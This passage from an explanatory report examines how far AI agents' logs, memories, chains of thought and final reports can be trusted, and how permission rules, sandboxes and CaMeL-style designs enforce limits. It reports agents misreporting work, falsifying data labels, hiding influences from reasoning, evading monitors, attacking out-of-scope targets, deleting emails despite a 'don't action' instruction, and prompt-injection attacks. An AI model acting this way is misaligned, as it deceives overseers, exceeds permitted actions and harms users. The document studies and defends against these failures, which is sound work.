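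Checkpoints are more automatic and less complete. Claude Code saves one before each user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session. According to Anthropic, they cover edits made with the agent's file-editing tools but not changes made by commands the agent runs in the command line. They also usually miss edits by sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of the job. An agent that frees up disk space would typically delete files by command, so the laptop owner could find nothing to restore in the rewind menu. Anthropic describes checkpoints as a tool for quick recovery within a session and recommends version control for permanent history.

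Restoring files can also leave a record that no longer matches what is on disk. Anthropic notes that rewinding files in its developer toolkit does not rewind the conversation. The model's next prompt may then describe edits that no longer exist.

### Memory files and hidden profiles

Claude Code and ChatGPT both carry information from one session to the next, but they differ in how much of it users can inspect. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two sets of plain text files. The user writes instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes "auto memory", which is on by default and holds notes about the user's preferences, corrections and current projects. The user can open both sets of files and edit or delete any line.

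Some lines in a memory file may not have been loaded into the model's context. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto-memory index when a session starts, and the model opens more detailed notes only when it needs them. The /context command lists the loaded files. Loaded lines are instructions, not enforced rules, so Anthropic recommends using a hook to block an action.

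The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that since an update in June 2026, ChatGPT's memory system has built a prose profile of the user from their conversations, in the background and without being asked. The user can read and correct a summary page, but OpenAI says this page may omit details or sources that the memory can draw on. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes future references less likely but does not delete the original source. Beneath an answer, ChatGPT may also list the past chats or files it used.

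Claude Code and ChatGPT both write memories unprompted. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, most of which the AI had initiated and many of which contained psychological or personal information. The important difference is that a Claude Code user reads the same text that the model receives, while a ChatGPT user reads a summary of it. If ChatGPT has wrongly inferred something and the summary leaves it out, the user has no line to correct.

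The less inspectable memory may well be more useful. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in 2024, saved only facts that users asked it to save. The Decoder reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, success at recalling facts rose from 41.5% with that version to 82.8% with the new one. These figures compare two versions of ChatGPT's memory, so they do not show that an equally thorough memory in readable files would do worse.

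### What stays out of view

Even a complete event log leaves out the model's internal computation, and a model's visible reasoning is just more output.

A log can also contain text that was no longer in the model's input. Models accept a limited amount of text, so in long sessions the harness replaces older messages with a summary. If the laptop owner says at the start, "Keep everything from 2019", and the summary omits it, a later reader will see the instruction in the log and conclude that the agent ignored it. Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation can disappear this way, whereas Claude Code reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk. The OpenHands toolkit records each replacement as an event that lists the removed messages, so a reader can work out what the model no longer had.

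When the main agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the log of the main conversation may show little more than its instructions and the sub-agent's answer, unless the harness also keeps the sub-agent's own transcript. In Claude Code, most sub-agents do not receive the main conversation's auto memory, so the sub-agent doing the work may never receive a preference that the owner can see in the memory file.

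On a hosted service, the local record ends when the request leaves the user's machine. Dai and colleagues obtained one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their own ledger exactly. The match confirms what the two sides exchanged but doesn't show what the provider's servers did with it, including any work such as ChatGPT's background profiling.

Records may also be deleted before anyone checks them. Claude Code's transcripts are stored unencrypted on the user's computer and contain everything that passes through a tool, including any passwords in the files it reads. There are therefore good reasons to delete them, and Claude Code does so after 30 days by default. Users can also switch off recording. If the clinic's agent had run on 2 November under the same default, and nobody noticed the mistake until Lewis's appointment on 11 December, the log would already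 have been deleted.

### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the requirement to these dates.

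Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so the clinic's scheduling assistant may fall outside the rule. Zhao objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. On that reading, a provider could comply with a log that only its own harness writes.

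## How far an agent's own account of its work can be believed

When the clinic's agent reported that both patients were booked for 12 November, its message was easy to read but false. Agents also describe their work in the reasoning a model produces before it acts, usually called its chain of thought, and in any plan they announce before starting. Researchers call a text faithful if it reflects what actually produced the agent's actions. A person may be able to follow all three kinds of text even if none of them is faithful.

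The log showed that the clinic agent's claim about the bookings was false, but no log can confirm an agent's stated reason for a choice. Researchers therefore test such reasons indirectly.

### Whether models admit to using a hint

One such test plants an influence and checks whether the model mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a simple version. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is not the model's first answer. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. Faithfulness is the share of these switches in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

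Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1. Later papers cite different figures for how often the models mentioned the hints they used. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives rates as low as 25% for some types of hint, while *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives 1–20%. On either figure, the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

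Results since then vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 evaluation in which 12 openly available models scored between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted the score better than model size did. The paper also cites evidence that reinforcement learning which rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held steady. That makes sense, because such training doesn't reward faithful explanations.

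A model's answer may be less candid than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword analysis in which open models acknowledged the hint they were given in 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. If the same holds for agents, a user who reads only the closing message gets the less candid account.

Hint tests can also mislead. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might make a model reconsider answer C and find good grounds for it, and those grounds would then be part of the true explanation. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on it, so counting keywords can make a model seem either less or more faithful than it is. The paper's experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes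 the opposite problem, in which a model appears faithful but is still hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors. For someone supervising an agent, the more useful property is therefore monitorability, which is whether a reader can work out from the reasoning what the model did and what influenced it.

### Readable reasoning that leaves things out

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) splits monitorability into legibility, meaning that a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning that the text contains everything a human would need to reach the same output. "These files are old, so I'll delete them" is legible, but it lacks coverage if the model also assumed that the owner had a backup. The researchers used a language model to grade both parts and found high monitorability in several leading models. *Chain of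 Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which has signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

Some of that fragility concerns plain readability. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that OpenAI recently published excerpts of its agents' reasoning with "plain-language interpretations" beside them, presumably because readers could not follow the originals. But reasoning in good English can still be unfaithful, and Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this happens:

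- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Hint tests look for this.
- The model may need the extra computation that writing provides, although the words do not describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as expected.
- The wording may carry a hidden meaning. Researchers test for this by paraphrasing the reasoning, since a drop in performance suggests that the exact words mattered.

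No single test covers all three, and no leading developer publishes results for a full set.

Models are also getting better at answering questions without writing out any reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) asked models more than 30,000 questions and made them answer directly. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people a little over three minutes, and this length had doubled roughly every year for six years. Their median forecast was more than 7 minutes by 2028 and more than 25 by 2030. GPT-6 Astra may already be ahead of that trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that suggest the equivalent figure rose about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, but a model that needs less written reasoning can leave more out of what it writes.

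### The decline OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In the tests behind this conclusion, Astra works on a task, and a second model, the monitor, then answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores badly.

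OpenAI varied what the monitor could read. Monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths when they could read only the chain of thought, and generally did worse on Astra when they could read both the reasoning and the actions. They did consistently better on Astra when they could read only the actions and outputs, although in one test this was because Astra hid a forbidden disclosure more clumsily.

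Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at greater length, but it persisted in a test on health questions in which the prompt included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared independent of it, much as in the hint experiments. Astra's final answers credited the opinion more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning was less candid than Sol's.

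OpenAI also measured how well models can control their own reasoning when a user asks them to, for instance by writing it only in lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, a user told Astra to think about anything except the question, and it described sunlight on a wooden desk before answering correctly. This ability weakens the argument that a model's reasoning can be trusted because the model couldn't shape it even if it tried, though it doesn't prove that Astra disguises its reasoning in normal use.

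When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide misbehaviour, the model sometimes succeeded. In a test of sabotage inside a copy of OpenAI's codebase, it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that could read its reasoning and actions, but it had some success against OpenAI's production system. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task in unrelated text, and infers that the risk is mostly limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls the claim about concealment unjustified. Even if OpenAI is right, the range of tasks that need no written reasoning is growing.

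Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible, and Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's control over its reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety experts who worry less about Astra than about other companies extending a design that does more reasoning out of sight. The cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning is unknown, but OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain it.

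### Plans announced in advance

A plan is usually easy to follow, and because it predicts the agent's actions, the laptop owner can compare it with the log. She can also run a rough version of the alteration test described above by removing a step from the plan. If the agent carries out that step anyway, the plan was not controlling the agent.

Even if an agent followed the steps in its plan, the reason it gave for them may not be the real one. The plan "Delete old installers to save space" may match the log exactly even if the agent chose the folder because it misread the dates.

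An agent's stated awareness of a limit is weaker evidence of what it will do than a stated plan. OpenAI's card reports AISI simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests in which Astra appeared to have internet access. In a subset of runs likely to provoke overreach, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope, but often went on to attack targets outside it, so a supervisor reassured by that reasoning would have been wrong in many runs. It tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI does not know whether the model would act this way on real systems.

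### Misleading final reports

System cards published in 2026 document agents that misreported their work. OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and counted misleading claims in their final messages, such as false reports about completed actions, tests or work still running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the task needed a search tool that was not working, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Both comparisons used the highest reasoning setting and left out the standard instructions that OpenAI's products use to discourage such behaviour.

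The research organisation Apollo Research found a similar improvement in a simulated research project, which OpenAI's card also describes. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. This matters because asking the agent "are you sure?" is the easiest check a person can make. Apollo does not treat Astra's low rate as substantial evidence of good behaviour, partly because Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest.

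OpenAI's rerun of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents is a better guide to how often such behaviour occurs in everyday use. A monitor raised a low-severity flag on 13.62% of Astra's attempts and 19.46% of Sol's. These flags covered several kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical examples. Serious flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less, so some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This is less of a problem for the coding and search tests, which examine the content of the final message.

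Anthropic's models have also improved, according to secondhand accounts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reads that model's system card as showing better honesty, especially in agent work. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. It also reports that when the model broke rules, researchers regularly found internal signs of concealment, even when its written reasoning showed none. If the summary is accurate, a model's final reports can become more truthful while its written reasoning still omits something important.

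### Written norms for legible conduct

Developers also state in writing how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, asks Claude to be honest and to value "the ability of humans to understand and correct its dispositions and actions". Claude is also generally meant to avoid undermining human oversight, even when that makes it less helpful.

Anthropic generally prefers that Claude use judgment rather than follow strict rules, though it acknowledges that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Rules make a model more predictable and violations easier to identify, but judgment adapts better to new situations. Because people who supervise Claude often cannot compare its conduct with a simple rule, they depend more on its explanations.

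OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) lists ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes, including expressing uncertainty and "providing users with the information they need to make their own informed decisions". By that standard, a laptop agent that clears a browser's stored data should tell the owner that it has also signed her out of her websites.

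These documents show what the makers were aiming for, which gives users some grounds for what Lee and See call trust based on purpose, but they are weak evidence about performance. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the constitution, and the misreporting cases above came from models that OpenAI had trained to follow its Spec.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also train for legibility directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did so in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using a game in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a small model, the verifier, judges them. The prover earns rewards for solutions that the verifier accepts, which must be correct when it plays the "helpful" role and incorrect when it plays the "sneaky" role.

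Training proceeds in rounds. The verifier first learns to predict which solutions are correct. The provers then train against it, and the sneaky one learns to make errors that the verifier misses. In the next round the verifier learns from those errors, so the helpful prover must write solutions that a stricter verifier can tell apart from convincing fakes. The verifier is small because it stands in for a person who is less capable than the model or short of time.

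During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Time-limited human checkers, who had played no part in the training, became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The same process thus made one model's work easier to check and another model better at deceiving people, and someone reading a single polished solution might not know which kind of model wrote it.

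The method probably reduces accuracy somewhat compared with training for correct answers alone. The game gives a helpful prover little reward for a correct solution that the small verifier cannot follow, while ordinary training would reward it. But ordinary training can also make solutions less legible, which is the problem Kirchner and colleagues designed the game to counter.

A legible solution does not need to be faithful to how the model found the answer if the text contains everything needed to check it. If every step of a calculation is valid, it doesn't matter whether the model got the answer some other way. But an agent's claim to have moved two appointments has to be checked against the calendar, however clearly it is written.

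Applying similar pressure to the chain of thought is riskier. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in it can teach a model to hide its intentions while behaving just as badly. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. The company is now looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without rewarding concealment, and for ways to monitor a model's internal activity instead of its words.

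### What silence in a self-report is worth

The case for reading agents' accounts of themselves is that it catches misbehaviour that other methods miss. In OpenAI's standard tests, monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions. For example, deliberate underperformance looks like an honest failure when only the actions are visible. Davies and Bearman note OpenAI's statement that its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. OpenAI made that judgment about its own monitor after the event, but the test results are consistent with it.

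The case against believing an agent's own account is that its fluency reassures people more than it should. In *Hearsay*, the language models that read agents' records were similarly overconfident. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* goes further, saying that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely no longer work for what developers now use it for.

Both positions can be right, because an admission and a silence carry very different weight. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 20% chance that something improper influenced an agent's decision. Suppose also that the agent mentions such influences 25% of the time when they are present and never invents them. If the reasoning mentions one, she can be sure. If it doesn't, her estimate should fall only to

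$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80} \approx 16\%$$

If a model mentions 90% of such influences, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 2%. A clean chain of thought is therefore only as reassuring as the model's measured disclosure rate, which for Astra has fallen on several tests. Real agents also sometimes make false admissions, so admissions need some checking too.

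## Rules and barriers enforced outside the model

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages anyway. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but this had no effect, so she ran to the computer it was on and killed its processes.

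The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue attributes the failure to the size of her real inbox, which made the harness summarise older messages and leave her instruction out of the summary. She was not fully certain of the cause, though. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. The agent later wrote that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. That seems to conflict with her explanation, but Yue's question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence either way.

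Yue called it a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed (2026) also reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. She had assumed that a good record on a small inbox would carry over to a large one, where the harness behaved differently.

Yue's instruction existed only in the prompt, whereas an enforced limit is part of the harness, the operating system or the mail service. If the harness had held every archive or delete call until Yue pressed a button, the agent could not have made those changes without her approval, even after losing the instruction. After the incident, the agent wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting, but this is also only an instruction.

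### Permission rules and hooks

A permission rule assigns a verdict to a kind of tool call: allow it, ask a person, or deny it. If several rules match a call, systems commonly apply the strictest verdict, so "deny" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow". A call that matches no rule should not run by default, a principle security engineers call failing closed.

Suppose an owner asks an agent to tidy her inbox and gives the harness four rules:

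1. Allow reading and labelling any message.
2. Allow archiving any message that contains an unsubscribe link.
3. Ask before archiving any message from someone in the address book.
4. Deny deleting any message.

| Proposed call | Matching rules | Verdict | What the owner would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 400 messages "could archive" | 1 | Allow | Allow |
| Archive a choir newsletter sent by a friend | 2 and 3 | Ask | Ask |
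| Delete 200 old messages | 4 | Deny | Deny |
| Archive an insurer's notice that her cover ends on Friday | 2 | Allow | Leave it in the inbox |

The rules give the wrong result for the last call. The insurer puts an unsubscribe link in everything it sends, so the notice matches the same rule as an advertisement, and the owner may not see it until her cover has lapsed. The harness enforced the rule correctly, but an unsubscribe link is only a rough sign that a message doesn't matter. The fourth rule limits the damage, since she can still find the notice in the archive.

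A hook can draw finer distinctions because its script can examine a call's arguments before returning a decision. The owner's hook could look up the message and return "ask" if it arrived within the past week. The hook could also count calls and deny every archive request after the twentieth in a minute, which would have cut short a runaway agent like Yue's.

*APPA* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, keeps an append-only event log, and a tool's rules can require that an earlier event has or has not occurred. The model can propose any action but cannot authorize its own actions.

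A developer can also write a hook that passes the question to a second language model. That hook is no longer a deterministic control.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

Many rules for coding agents match the text of a command. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) point out in *Language-Based Agent Control* that people usually want a rule about resources, such as "the agent may change anything in this folder". A rule about commands has to anticipate every way of writing a command, which leads to long, opaque approval requests and occasional gaps. In March 2026, for example, a faulty update to Claude Code left parts of some combined commands unchecked.

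A sandbox restricts what the agent's running process can do. If the operating system lets the process write to only one folder, it blocks writes anywhere else, whether they come from a file-editing tool, a typed command or a script the agent has just written. But a typical sandbox applies one set of allowed folders and network addresses to the whole process, so it cannot express a policy such as "never send customer A's data to customer B".

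With narrow credentials, the outside service enforces the limit. If Yue's mail provider had given the agent an access token for reading and labelling only, the provider would have refused the deletions whatever went wrong in the prompt or the harness. This works only if services offer such fine-grained permissions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists delegation and fine-grained authorization for agents as open problems. It presents revocation as more promising, because agents work slowly compared with ordinary automated services, so a service may have time to check before each action whether a permission is still valid.

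Zhou and colleagues propose a barrier that checks an agent's program before it runs. In their main example, an agent compiles bibliographies of computer science papers. It must write its programs in a language with a type checker, which rejects programs that combine the wrong kinds of data. The type checker allows only records fetched from DBLP, an established database, to go into the output file. The agent can sort and filter these records but cannot make one up.

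On 100 such tasks, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. The restricted agent made no such errors in 925 citations. Nobody was attacking either agent, so an enforced rule can also prevent ordinary mistakes, as long as someone can define the mistake in terms of where data came from.

### Three requirements for a reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for judging such barriers since James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. Anderson called the component that decides on each access a reference monitor. It must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Agent hooks meet these requirements unevenly.

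Hooks are weakest on the requirement to be always invoked. The harness runs a hook once per tool call, so if a call starts a script that changes a thousand files, the hook receives only the command that started the script. An agent may also have a second route to the same resource. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 research proposals and tried five commercial agents. In ChatGPT's chat mode, they had to approve actions on a connected Gmail account. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. A sandbox covers local files better than a hook does, and the mail service is the best place to enforce rules on mail because every change to the mailbox goes through it.

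A hook depends on the sandbox for protection against tampering. It is normally a file, switched on by a line in a settings file, so the owner has to keep both files outside the folders that the agent can write to. She also has to decide what happens when the script crashes or takes too long, because if the harness runs the call anyway, the hook's limit isn't enforced.

The main advantage of hooks is their small size. A competent person can read twenty lines of code and test them on a few dozen calls. But a hook works only if the harness calls it and applies its decision, and the harness has much more code. Of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey, 11 based their policies on formal methods, and none proved that the code enforcing the policy was correct. Michael and Roesner think such proofs are worth the effort because enforcement is a small part of an agent.

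Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) wrote a harness in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the harness limits how untrusted or secret data can influence results. The theorem holds for every program the harness runs, including programs that the model writes.

### Separating the request from the data

The text an agent reads can change what it sets out to do, even when its individual actions are limited. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Developers can train models to resist these attacks, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

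CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how it works. Suppose the clinic's receptionist writes, "Summarise today's referral letters and email the summary to Dr Osei."

1. A planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the letters. It writes a short program that fetches the letters, has them summarised, and emails the summary to Dr Osei.
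2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It gives the letters to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and can only return text. The planning model sees neither the letters nor the summary.
3. The interpreter tracks which sources each value depends on and labels the value accordingly.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy, and blocks the call if they do not comply.

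If one letter contains a hidden instruction to send the patient list to a stranger, that instruction can spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the planning model finished the program before the system opened the letter. At most, the letters' contents can determine which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows.

The labels deal with the remaining danger, which is that an attacker alters the data inside a legitimate step. This is information-flow control, a method that computer scientists developed for ordinary software in the 1970s. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rules for agents. One label records whether a value is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Another records who may read the value. If $z$ is derived from $x$ and $y$, then

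$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose Dr Osei, the receptionist and the practice manager may read a referral letter, while Dr Osei, the manager and the laboratory may read a test result. A summary of both may go only to Dr Osei and the manager. An email passes the check if all its recipients are permitted readers.

A separate policy requires that, for actions with lasting consequences, the decision to act and any argument that matters come from trusted data. If the receptionist names Dr Osei, the address is trusted. If she writes "reply to whoever signed the letter", the address comes from the letter, which is untrusted, so a system with this policy would block the email or ask her.

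FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, relaxes the separation by letting its planner open an untrusted document when needed. From then on, the planner's context counts as untrusted, so later consequential calls fail the check unless a person approves them.

### How much work CaMeL still completes

According to Kolluri and colleagues, the papers on CaMeL and FIDES report that task completion falls by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while some of the data they read contains attacks. Later tests show larger losses for CaMeL. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with recent models, alongside Elba, their own system based on type checking. Without policy checks, CaMeL still splits the planner from the data, so neither column for CaMeL represents an undefended agent:

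| Model | CaMeL, no policy checks | CaMeL, policy checks | Elba, no policy checks | Elba, policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Splitting the planner from the data thus left most tasks feasible, and the policy checks caused most of the drop in task success. Garby and colleagues found the same on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the checks halved CaMeL's success rate. Their own agent, with its checks always on, had about the same success rate as CaMeL without checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. All three comparisons come from papers that present a rival to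 CaMeL. Zhou and colleagues also used a different policy for Elba, so their table doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

The strongest argument for enforcing a limit outside the model is that, in Zhou and colleagues' tests, the protection held even when the model had failed completely. Every model they tested resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks even with the checks switched off, but those attacks are old, and OpenAI's automated attack system has consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by making the part of Elba that reads untrusted data follow any instructions it read. Between 16% and 42% of attacks then succeeded without the policy, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The policy also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%.

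*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o, and reports that attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time when the only defense was a repeated reminder of the user's request, and 0.6% under FIDES's policy. Some of that 0.6% could be scoring error. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 29 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful attacks on Elba and found no violation in any of them.

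Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers usually measure how much a defense reduces an agent's usefulness. The defended agent gets no help from people, while the undefended agent takes every consequential action as if somebody had approved it. In practice, cautious users of an undefended agent would have to approve those actions one by one. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted only tasks completed without needing approval. When every consequential action required approval, o3-mini, a 2025 model, completed 24.3% of tasks this way. Basic flow control raised this to 35.5% and FIDES to 50.1%. Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, gives the planner the policy so that it can plan around it, and reached 59.1%. The comparison is fair if approvals exist only to stop attacks. People also use approvals to catch the model's own errors, and Kolluri and colleagues accept that flow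 control cannot replace them for that purpose.

Planning everything in advance is harder when the agent operates a computer by clicking and typing, because the program must allow for whatever might appear on the screen. In the 2026 study *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, plans for computer use averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

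CaMeL's protection also does not automatically carry over when one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first correctly treated some retrieved text as untrusted but then included it in a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. They fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, with the labels attached. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and never with the separate channels. The separate channels reduced task success, though only modestly for the most capable models.

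### What commercial agents offer

Products in use lag behind this research. Michael and Roesner identified three recurring aims in the 21 proposals: low user effort, formally grounded policies and deterministic enforcement. Twelve proposals had deterministic enforcement and twelve tried to reduce user effort, but none fully achieved all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

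Michael and Roesner then set permissions in five products during May and June 2026, gave each agent tasks, and checked whether it kept to the settings. Most of the products relied on frequent approval requests. The usual alternative was a language model that reviewed actions in the user's place, often with little indication of when it was doing so:

- The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and a record in the browser marked the call as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.
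- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened.
- OpenAI's Codex had a clearly marked setting for automated review, switched off by default. Once on, it applied to every tool in the session.

These products change quickly, so the faults may no longer exist, and they are closed-source, so outsiders can't tell exactly how the enforcement worked. The Claude case is still instructive because a user who selects "Needs approval" can reasonably assume that ordinary code will stop the action, and will probably supervise the agent less closely as a result. If a model can waive the requirement, she is less protected than she thinks. She could check by asking for a harmless draft and seeing whether the approval request appears, but few users would think to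 try this.

### What a rule cannot judge

Even a perfectly enforced rule checks only the form of an action, such as its tool, file, recipient or label. The insurer's notice went to the archive because its form matched the rule, regardless of its meaning. Better rules reduce this problem, as the DBLP example shows, but someone has to foresee the mistake and find a formal property that distinguishes it. No label distinguishes a good summary of a referral letter from one that omits the patient's allergy.

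An action can comply with every permission and still be overreach. An agent with access to a folder for one job may use it to reorganise files that nobody mentioned. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. Owners can instead grant permissions for a single task and let them expire when it ends. This reduces the risk of overreach but doesn't eliminate it, because the agent still has to interpret the task. Owners also have to set permissions more often.

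Strict rules block legitimate work, as the CaMeL results show, but Zhou and colleagues defend them as filters. If the policy is sound, every call that passes complies with it, so the harness can run those calls and refer only the rest to a person. A false alarm then interrupts the task instead of ending it, provided that somebody is available and has enough information to decide.

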